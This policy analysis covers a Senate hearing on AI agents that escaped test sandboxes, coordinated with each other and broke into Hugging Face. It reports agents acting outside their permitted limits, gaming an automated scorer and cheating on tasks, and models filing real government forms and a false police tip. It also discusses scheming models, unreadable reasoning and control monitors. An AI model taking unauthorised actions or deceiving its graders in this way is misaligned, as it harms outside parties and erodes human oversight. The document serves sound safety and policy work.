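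The evidence for "industry-wide" is weaker. METR's May report covered four companies, and most of the incidents came from METR's own tests or from Anthropic's publications. Amazon was not one of the four, although The Decoder lists it among the companies with which METR has run pilot assessments. The incidents also provide little evidence about developers that have never given METR access, including those in China.

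The other weakness concerns cooperation, the most alarming feature of the July attack. The best-documented cases of agents finding each other and working together without permission all involved OpenAI's agents, which the company had trained to cooperate. These cases are the notes the agents left from May onward, the German website and the July message boards. Other companies' agents might do the same if trained the same way, but the public evidence did not yet show them doing so.

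Moody objects to calling any of these agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and obscures other problems. The objection applies to the hearing's title more than to the evidence. When Wijk and colleagues write that agents knew they were out of bounds, they mean that the agents acknowledged this in their written reasoning. A reader can accept that finding without deciding whether the agents have anything like human intentions.

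### Publishing what models can do

Krishnan reports that Painter called for more public disclosure about the capabilities of frontier models, the most advanced ones, and about incidents involving them. The two kinds of disclosure would have helped in different ways before July.

Companies already publish a good deal about what their released models can do, but a rule that applied only to public releases would have missed the research model behind most of the July attack. In January 2025, METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which explains why testing models just before release does not adequately manage risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published the day before the hearing, similarly argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development.

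Before July, OpenAI could usefully have disclosed that it was training a model to persist at tasks for a long time and to work with other agents. Outside researchers might then have asked what such agents would do if they found a way to communicate during a test meant for agents working alone, and whether anyone was reading the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI could have raised these questions itself, but outsiders would have had less reason to assume that the answers were reassuring.

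A capability score can also be misleading unless the company reports how often the model cheated. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was more than 20 times as long when cheating counted as success as when it counted as failure. A company could make the same model look far more or less capable by publishing only one of these estimates.

This kind of disclosure can reveal research plans to competitors, and detailed results from hacking tests can help attackers choose a model. A company could avoid most of these problems by publishing what a model can do and how it was tested, without explaining how it was trained or including working attacks.

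### Publishing what has gone wrong

More disclosure of incidents would probably have made a bigger difference before July. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, OpenAI researchers described the notes for other agents in a Black Hat talk. That talk came twelve weeks after the first known note. Moody and Senator Blumenthal both write that OpenAI appears to have known about the posts on the German website long before they became public.

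Hugging Face found in mid-July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in. It would have had an obvious company to call if OpenAI had announced in June that its agents were reaching the internet from tests that were supposed to be isolated, and were leaving messages for each other on other people's websites. That announcement alone would not have let Hugging Face prevent the attack, because it would not have known that it was a target.

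Other AI companies could also have checked their own tests sooner. Anthropic announced the review of its evaluation runs soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. If that disclosure prompted the review, a disclosure in June might have prompted it a month or more earlier.

Disclosure depends on a company recognising that it has something to disclose. OpenAI says its leaders did not know about the message board in early July, so an honest notice on July 5 might have mentioned only a break-in and an overloaded package service.

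### METR's plan for finding causes

METR had already published a more detailed proposal for dealing with this problem. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* appeared on July 28, according to METR's list of updates, the day before OpenAI announced the outside assessment. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. The proposal, which METR made as an organisation, goes well beyond the call for disclosure that Krishnan reports.

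Under the plan, as The Decoder summarises it, AI companies would keep systematic logs of misalignment incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

An investigation would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed over time, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned repairs would reliably fix the cause.

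To answer these questions, METR wants outsiders to be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts, run the models and search the training data. Nobody could read all that data, so an AI model would sort it according to written instructions. For example, investigators could have the model mark every training run in which an agent left a message for another agent, then check how often those runs earned a reward.

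Such a search can show that training rewarded a habit, but the agents might have behaved the same way without that reward. METR suggests a stronger test called an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how behaviour changes. Suppose the original model looks for other agents in 40 of 100 impossible tasks. If a second copy, trained without the runs that rewarded such messages, did so in five, those runs would explain most of the behaviour. If it still did so in 38, investigators would have to look for another cause.

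Training a large model twice is expensive, and a smaller model may not behave the same way. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could publish basic facts sooner. The August investigation was one of the narrower ones, since its terms left out the causes in OpenAI's training.

The August dates give a rough idea of whether METR's plan could have helped before July. Wijk and colleagues published their findings 28 days after their first visit. An equally long investigation that began on June 1, soon after an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission, would have finished on June 29, nine days before the main message board began. One that began after the alert on June 27 would have finished too late, although the investigators could have told OpenAI about the message board within days.

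Probably no one would have ordered an investigation on June 1. METR wants to reserve deep investigations for the most serious incidents, and an agent leaving messages while looking for a missing file would not have seemed like one. The log would probably have been more useful at that stage, because someone could have noticed that the events in May and June were connected.

But the log would have to include the right evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive information such as chains of thought. An entry for July 4 that said only "package service overloaded, now rebuilt" would have left out the cause. Attaching a few transcripts would have shown agents asking each other for help. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the service, so a rule to save evidence before making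 repairs might have been as valuable as the log.

### Whether companies should be able to refuse

The main objection to METR's approach is that a company can refuse access or set conditions on it, as OpenAI did with the August investigation. Wijk and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it had also "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" its main research model. A commenter on their report saw no good reason to lock out OpenAI's own researchers permanently. An encrypted model still exists, so an investigator with legal authority might have been able to get it restored and run it under supervision.

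A company with more to hide could also have refused to let anyone in. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* argued soon after the attack that Congress had to step in. The day before the hearing, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) called on the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Toh writes for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. At the hearing, LaCasse reports, Kokotajlo asked Congress to make companies disclose their incident logs, and Hobbhahn asked it to consider requiring companies to give independent researchers employee-level access.

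The critic who wanted AI investigators to have the same powers as plane crash investigators was referring to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that can subpoena records and witnesses. Manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts, but the board writes its own conclusions. It can recommend changes but not impose them. Federal law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. The same protection could matter for AI companies, since OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over the attack when Painter testified.

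The United States has also tried a weaker model, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to study major cyberattacks. The board could not subpoena evidence, but Microsoft cooperated with it, and in 2024 it published a severe report on the company's security failures. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025. A voluntary system can therefore produce critical findings, but it depends on the company's cooperation and, if it sits inside a government department, on that department's support.

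The July House bills on halting and auditing models, described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would not clearly fill this gap, because audits check whether a company's defences are adequate rather than investigate why they failed in a particular incident.

METR's reasons for starting with independent researchers are mostly practical. The researchers can begin as soon as a company agrees, and they can publish basic facts from a narrow investigation while a longer one continues. METR has also engaged with compulsory reporting. In 2024, it sent the Commerce Department suggestions on a proposed rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government.

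Cotra, in a personal capacity, raises the broader worry that people are discussing verification and auditing before there is much to verify, though she considers both valuable. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She therefore wants the evidence about risk made public, so that others can judge it and develop better standards.

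This is a good argument against giving auditors a checklist too soon, but a much weaker one against the power to compel evidence, because companies hold most of the evidence that Cotra wants published. An investigator with that power could find out who restarted the tests in July, or what the training runs had rewarded, before safety standards are settled.

METR also has an interest in the outcome, because it would be an obvious choice to carry out the investigations it recommends. In August, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. A federal body could make METR less dependent on the companies' goodwill by obtaining the records itself and hiring METR or others to analyse them.

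Whoever holds the records will have to protect them. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A government office that collected chains of thought, stolen credentials and working attacks from several AI companies would be a much more attractive target than METR.

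Congress would also have to decide what triggers an investigation. Unlike a plane crash, the May warning signs at OpenAI did not look like a disaster. Congress could require a report whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission or takes administrator control of a system outside its task. OpenAI's agents had done the first by May 26 and did the second on June 26, so this rule would have produced two reports before the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they were seeing.

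## How senators and the other witnesses responded

Painter mainly asked Congress for better information about AI agents. Senator Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause, and much of the hearing was about how the law could make them do so. Two of the other witnesses warned that later incidents could be much harder to detect. A third described how attackers already use AI against a water utility, and the fourth explained why prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone over the July attack.

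### Hobbhahn on models that hide their aims

Marius Hobbhahn testified about scheming. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) defines a scheming model as one that knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals while concealing its abilities and intentions. Hobbhahn calls this a new kind of insider threat because the model seems to be helping its user while secretly working against them.

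The July agents fit part of this definition. They tried to deceive an automated scorer and knowingly went outside their task, but they showed no sign of hiding how capable they were, and their only goal was to pass the test they had been given. Painter's evidence therefore supports Hobbhahn on deception more than on models having lasting goals of their own. According to Liu, Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said that "next time, we may not be so lucky."

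Hobbhahn argued that models are improving faster than the methods for controlling them. Claude could make a program for training a small AI model run three times as fast in May 2025, and 52 times as fast by April 2026. He also wrote that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures show very fast growth in one kind of skill, but researchers have no comparable measure for alignment, so his claim that alignment is falling behind depends partly on his own judgement.

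His concern about readable reasoning has firmer support. His reply of "minus 12 months" to Senator Gallego referred to an OpenAI model. Researchers had found that its reasoning was not entirely in English and they could not fully understand it. A company could train a second model to translate the reasoning, but Hobbhahn called that "a very brittle solution". The August investigation lends some support to his view, because the AI helpers used in it sometimes misdescribed what agents had done even when the reasoning was in plain English.

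Hobbhahn wanted Congress to consider requiring AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable and to monitor agents during training, testing and use. He also recommended embedded evaluations, in which independent researchers with employee-level access test models throughout development. These researchers would already be inside the company when a serious incident happened, while METR's plan would bring in outside investigators afterwards. An embedded evaluator might have understood the messages an OpenAI team saw in late May, although OpenAI's own staff saw them and missed their significance. Apollo does this kind of work, so Hobbhahn, like Painter, was recommending something that could benefit his own organisation.

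### Kokotajlo on AI that does AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. He told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, by automating AI research. He saw about a 50 percent chance that they would automate this research by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn also thought that fully automated AI researchers could arrive within two years.

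Kokotajlo said AI already writes almost all the code at these companies, and he quoted OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." If AI also takes over the rest of the research, Kokotajlo expects a company's staff to become something like a board of directors, relying on AI to explain what is happening. He said the companies would then have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. A group 250 times as large as the 1,200 agents on the July message board would have 300,000 agents. Three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts without help from AI, and they would have even less chance of checking an incident on that scale.

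Kokotajlo agreed with Painter that the July agents knew they were acting outside their task. He added that they had apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. If so, OpenAI could not have relied on those scores for a warning. He expects such tests to become even less useful as models get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

Kokotajlo was more critical of the access OpenAI gave METR's investigators than they were themselves; they had called the company very forthcoming. He compared their six days to investigating one worker's death at Jurassic Park while the owners refuse to answer questions about the other dinosaur escapes. The comparison exaggerates how little OpenAI shared, but he was right that the agreement left out the May message boards and the July 19 break-in at OpenAI.

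His boldest proposal, which went well beyond disclosure, was to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power this way, and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10 percent. That would leave a company with a fifth of its current research computing and 80 percent more for other work, such as serving customers and safety research. However, a regulator would have to decide what counts as research. A company can learn how to build its next model by training one for customers, and safety experiments sometimes make models more capable. Painter's evidence gives reasons to worry about faster research, but it cannot show how large a cut would be enough.

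### Gaudette on attacks against utilities

Kurt Gaudette works for Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and power lines. He said AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on these systems, but not necessarily inventing new ones.

He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed an attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment, then rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. None worked, because the utility had replaced the default passwords.

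The Monterrey attack differed from the incident Painter described because a person wanted to break in and used AI to do it, whereas no person wanted agents to attack Hugging Face in July. Keeping models' reasoning readable or inspecting an AI company's tests would do little to stop an attacker who deliberately uses a model to hack.

But the same defences can help in both cases. Replacing default passwords stopped the attack in Monterrey, and the July agents first got in using credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Gaudette warned that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face even though it had an automated intrusion detection system, so an agent that ended up in a small water utility's network might go unnoticed for longer.

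### Incidents that nobody reports

Senator Kim said policymakers do not know how many AI agent incidents happen, because companies may never report many of them. Painter wanted disclosure to address this problem. According to Roll Call, Kim also said outside input was needed to ensure that companies' voluntary commitments "are not just empty declarations".

Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about transparency in the AI industry and about laws on information sharing and incident reporting. She also raised fraud and harm to children. Her questions suggest that she was open to part of Painter's approach, although most Republicans on the subcommittee emphasised competition with China.

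Gaudette wanted Congress to update the laws on how organisations share information about attacks and to give operators a clearer federal contact. Such a contact might have connected Hugging Face and OpenAI sooner in July.

### Hawley's liability bill

At the hearing, Hawley said he wanted AI companies to follow the rule "If you break it, you pay for it." He mentioned recent AI-related attacks on the Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Australian government. He also accused AI executives of admitting that their product was out of control while denying responsibility for it. According to LaCasse, Hawley opposed the antitrust exemption the companies were seeking as part of a national AI law.

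The bill he had announced the day before would cover reckless deployment by users as well as reckless design by AI companies. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to people who use an agent to commit crimes. At the hearing, he gave examples of possible harm, such as an agent crashing a hospital emergency room or shutting down a bank.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the bill as the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives its main terms:

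- An operator would be liable, criminally and civilly, for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable, criminally and civilly, if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

Murphy said executives could go to prison. The developer clause is tougher than the phrase "reckless design" suggests. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and ignores it, whereas someone who "should have known" about it may never have noticed it. Courts often use the "should have known" standard to decide who should pay compensation, but it would be an unusually low standard for a serious crime.

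The bill is milder than "if you break it, you pay for it". Under its reported terms, a developer with reasonable safeguards could avoid liability even if its agents broke into a hospital. Krishnan describes Hawley as seeking "strict developer liability", but strict liability legally means that a company pays for harm it causes however careful it was.

### What each law would require after July

Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, they would read "like a criminal indictment" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Under current law, though, an AI agent cannot commit a crime as an employee can, so a prosecutor has to show that a person at the company had the necessary intent.

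Several kinds of law might apply, and each would require something different:

| Legal route | Who could bring the case | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Hugging Face, or someone else who suffered a loss | OpenAI did not take reasonable care, and this caused the loss |
| Product liability | Someone harmed by a product | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
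| Strict liability, as Ohm proposes | Someone who suffered a serious harm that the law covers | An agent that OpenAI developed or ran caused the harm |
| Current federal hacking law, in a criminal case | Federal prosecutors | OpenAI intended the access and knew the facts that made it unauthorised |
| Developer clause of the Hawley and Murphy bill | The US attorney general or a state attorney general | OpenAI lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agents could hack |

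#### Negligence

A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonably careful company would have. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose that running chain-of-thought monitors on the ExploitGym tests would have cost $100,000 and cut the chance of a $4 million break-in from 5 percent to 1 percent. The monitors would have prevented $160,000 in losses on average, so leaving them off would have been careless. If the chance without them had been only one in 1,000, they would have prevented at most $4,000 on average, and leaving them off would look reasonable.

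The case would therefore depend heavily on how likely a break-in seemed before July 11. The warning signs in May and June favour Hugging Face, and so does the fact that OpenAI already had suitable monitors. OpenAI could reply that its leaders did not know about the message board and that nobody had seen hundreds of agents join an attack before.

Hugging Face would also have to show that OpenAI's carelessness caused the break-in. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have raised the alarm before the break-in would support that claim. The type of loss may be a harder problem, because courts in many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly the cost of staff time, outside help and replacing credentials. OpenAI could also argue that exposed credentials and slow weekend alerts made Hugging Face partly responsible.

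#### Product liability

Hawley called AI agents "a product" at the hearing, and Ohm named state product-liability claims as one existing way to hold companies accountable. Product liability fits the July attack poorly because it usually applies to companies that sell or distribute something. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI did release the other main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but in July the company was running it on its own computers.

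It would fit better if a customer bought an agent to manage its accounts and the agent broke into the customer's bank. The customer or the bank could then ask whether a defect made the agent unsafe for ordinary use.

#### Strict liability

Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers and the companies that use their agents liable even if they followed every safety rule, at least when an agent causes serious injury or death. Liu's account also includes damage to critical infrastructure. A similar rule generally requires a construction company that blasts rock with dynamite to pay for a neighbour's broken windows, even if it took every precaution.

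In the July case, this would remove most of the argument about what OpenAI knew and whether its tests were reasonable. The company has acknowledged that its agents were responsible. But nobody reported an injury or death, so this would apply only if Hugging Face qualified as critical infrastructure. A broad definition might include Hugging Face, because the federal government counts information technology among its critical infrastructure sectors. A narrow one might cover only systems like Monterrey's water supply.

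The best reason for strict liability is that outsiders struggle to learn what went wrong inside an AI company. METR's investigators were invited in and still could not study OpenAI's training or safeguards. Under strict liability, a victim could win compensation without proving carelessness, and so without most of that information. But a careful company would pay as much for an accident as a careless one, and might become reluctant to run risky tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Limiting the rule to the worst harms, as Ohm suggests, would reduce that problem but leave most incidents like July's to negligence law.

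#### Criminal hacking law

Under the Justice Department's policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors should be ready to prove that a defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. The agents' written reasoning shows what many of them knew, but not what anyone at OpenAI knew. No public evidence shows that an employee ordered or approved the attack.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson that he would not pursue such a charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney who works on AI and cybersecurity, disagreed about future cases. He argued that the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, but that no company can say so after several incidents.

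Bailey has the stronger argument about July. Knowing that agents sometimes attack other companies is closer to recklessness than to intending a particular break-in, and even the parts of the law that punish reckless damage apply only if someone intentionally accessed the computer. Kajunju's point would be stronger under the new bill. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could hack, so it knew they could. A case under the developer clause would then depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the unused monitors and the decision to keep the package service would be hard to defend.

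The Constitution bars Congress from punishing an act that was not a crime at the time, so the criminal part of the bill could apply only to attacks after it became law.

#### Civil lawsuits and hidden evidence

Ohm also proposed letting people sue AI developers under the hacking law when an agent's attack causes them losses. The law already allows some civil suits, but only against someone who has violated it, which again raises the problem of intent. For now, he thought state negligence claims and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair or deceptive practices could hold companies accountable, but he preferred a clear new law to "a lot of confusing case law".

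Lawsuits could also produce some of the information Painter wanted. In a civil case, a plaintiff can usually demand internal messages and question employees under oath, which METR's investigators could not do. But this works only if a victim sues. Companies that depend on each other may prefer to settle privately, and judges can seal sensitive documents. Liability also arises only after damage, so it cannot replace early reports of incidents that have not yet hurt anyone.

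### Testing at the Department of Energy

At the hearing, Blumenthal urged support for another bill that he and Hawley had introduced in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, foreign adversaries using a system as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market.

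The two senators had already used the summer's incidents to argue for a government programme. In September they wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Painter's evidence partly supports them. METR can assess only companies that agree to take part, whereas a government programme could require participation. The department's laboratories also have large computers and staff who can handle classified information, which would help them test whether a model could help build weapons.

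Like the other testing proposals, the programme would have missed most of the July attackers unless it covered models that companies use internally. Its scope is also very broad. Laboratory tests can measure whether a model tries to escape a sandbox, but not whether it will harm the labour market. Like the Cyber Safety Review Board, the programme would depend on the support of the department that housed it.

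### The argument over China

Republicans on the subcommittee mostly worried that regulation would slow American companies. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted AI development to continue with stronger safeguards. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said.

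Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of this concern. He said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing AI could disadvantage the United States if China did not accept similar limits.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the assumption about China. He pointed out that the Chinese government severely restricts the internet and social media, and asked why it would allow uncontrolled agents in an economy and society it manages so closely.

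Gallego is probably right that China's leaders would not tolerate agents that attack Chinese systems or undermine the government's control. But a government can want obedient AI and still want it quickly. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research that companies do not offer to the public, and the July attack came mostly from an unreleased research model. China could therefore regulate public chatbots strictly while leaving companies to manage the most relevant risk, which comes from unreleased models.

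Ernst's warning about falling behind applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. It is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's plan to slow AI research directly. Kokotajlo argued that slowing American companies could also slow China's most advanced AI. That is plausible if Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, but they may need that help less as they improve. The disclosure Painter called for would take far less time away from research. Hawley's liability bill falls somewhere between the two, since safeguards cost money but the bill would not stop a company from training a more capable model.

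Moving ahead without control also has a downside. If an American company's agents break into other American companies or government agencies, the United States gains little from having the more capable agents. This argument is strongest for safeguards that take little time or money, such as monitors a company already has, and weaker for long delays, where the harm from falling behind could be large and nobody can measure it in advance.

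### Where the bills stood by December

Neither Senate bill appears to have received a vote by early December 2026. The obstacles were clear before the hearing. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that would run until after the November election. President Trump wrote in September that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described agreement in Congress as elusive while Trump opposed regulation. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a fairly weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the election.

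It is unclear how far the liability bill had got in early October. A press release carried by Targeted News Service says Hawley and Murphy "announced" it, and LaCasse refers to plans to introduce it. But *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they had introduced it, which would mean they had formally filed it in the Senate.

Other members of Congress were working on competing plans. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help a victim like Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, Law360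 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A separate Senate draft from September would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions, known as a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, the override could weaken lawsuits like the one LASST filed in California, which relies partly on a state law that stops companies from blaming their AI.

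The Hawley and Blumenthal bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and so will the liability bill if the senators have filed it. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them. Congress was still holding hearings on the subject. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists a December 10 hearing on advanced AI and the country's readiness for a major incident, with the chief executive of Gaudette's company among the witnesses.

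## Incident reporting and outside access after the hearing, October to December 2026

Painter had asked Congress for fuller disclosure of incidents, and METR wanted outsiders to be able to investigate them inside the companies. In the two months after the hearing, AI companies disclosed more about incidents and allowed more outside investigation, and the White House began to demand fuller disclosure. Federal law did not yet require companies to do either.

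### The visa applications

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not hacked its systems.

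Most of the summer's known incidents came from cybersecurity tests, but this one came from the ordinary task of filling in a form. Nobody had asked the model to hack anything, but it responded to a broken task much as the ExploitGym agents had, by looking for another way to finish.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers similar cases. Some agents submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and others ran commands on a server or bypassed a fee to access data. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly to protect their systems and partly because they had asked it not to. The State Department's involvement instead became public through an official who spoke to Axios.

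Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That seems right for the visa forms, but it is less obvious for a false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, because detectives could have spent time on it.

### How long it took Anthropic to notice

The model sent the Philadelphia tip in July. Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months. The State Department learned of the August applications five to ten weeks after the model filed them, and of the May application more than four months after it was filed.

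Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew anything had happened. A rule requiring companies to report incidents as soon as they discover them would have shortened the delay in the visa case by a week or two. To shorten it by months, Anthropic would have had to search its records sooner.

In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which was in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage, and found nothing else as serious. The search apparently overlooked the visa applications, a different kind of incident, which came to light only later in September.

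The fourth incident is also some of the best evidence that outside access helps with reporting, because Anthropic might not have found the incident if it hadn't had to prepare records for someone else.

On October 23, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken its unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, a figure missing from earlier accounts of the British tests. That rate, about 21 percent, is far above the one in Anthropic's own July review, but the British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. An incident report therefore needs to include how many runs the company checked and what the agents could access, so that readers can interpret the count.

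### An order without a stated penalty

The White House responded on October 9, the day Anthropic published its report. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had recently set up, said in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm.

As Curi and colleagues point out, the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. It also did not define "incident", so, read literally, it would cover both the attack on Hugging Face and a chatbot giving someone a wrong phone number.

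The task force may still have some leverage. One of its co-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public. In September, OpenAI had published a voluntary plan for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. If a company made such a promise and then hid an incident, the commission could argue that the promise was deceptive, but a company that had promised nothing would be harder to pursue. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, said the companies' disclosures were good but depended on "their goodwill" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

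A few days after the statement, the task force held its first formal meeting and asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. His progress by early December is unclear.

### The federal definition of a control incident

The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to telling the government and the public about it.

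The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and thereby breaks the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. They define a "near-miss" as an event that was not itself an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The visa applications fit the definition fairly well. The model used the real website without being told to, which took it outside the practice environment that set the limits of its task. Anthropic could dispute whether 20 incomplete forms were "significant", and the agencies had left a scoring system for severity to future work.

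Ordinary cybersecurity rules would probably have missed the case, because they cover compromised computer systems, and nobody had compromised one. A 2022 federal law will eventually require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule putting it into effect was still awaiting White House review on November 10. The law also makes the victim responsible for reporting, and in July the victim did not know whose agents had broken in.

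Applying the agencies' definition would have caught the problem at OpenAI much earlier. Under it, the June 26 break-in was a control incident even though it affected no other company, and the notes agents left in May were at least a near-miss. A company following the practices would also have kept the agents' messages and checked its repairs before restarting the tests.

The agencies also warn companies against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Painter had told Congress that this was close to normal practice in the industry, because agents produce far more data than people can read. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that experts favour a mix of human oversight, technical controls and AI. Adding people does not guarantee a better result, as OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the June 27 alert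 and advised that the evaluation could continue. The recommended practices partly address this by asking senior leaders who have been briefed on the risks to take part in decisions to pause or restart work.

Officials had not decided how to share what they learned from such reports. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), sent out on November 2, lists information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers and users as areas for future work.

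### What California and New York require

Two states had passed laws with incident-reporting deadlines and fines. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the main deadline as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's deadline drops to 24 hours when an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

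| Rule | Who must report | How fast | Would the July attack have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House statement | All AI companies | Immediately | Yes, read literally |
| Federal key practices | Nobody, but aimed at those training or testing highly capable agents | No binding deadline | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days | Possibly |
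| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | Possibly, had it been in force |

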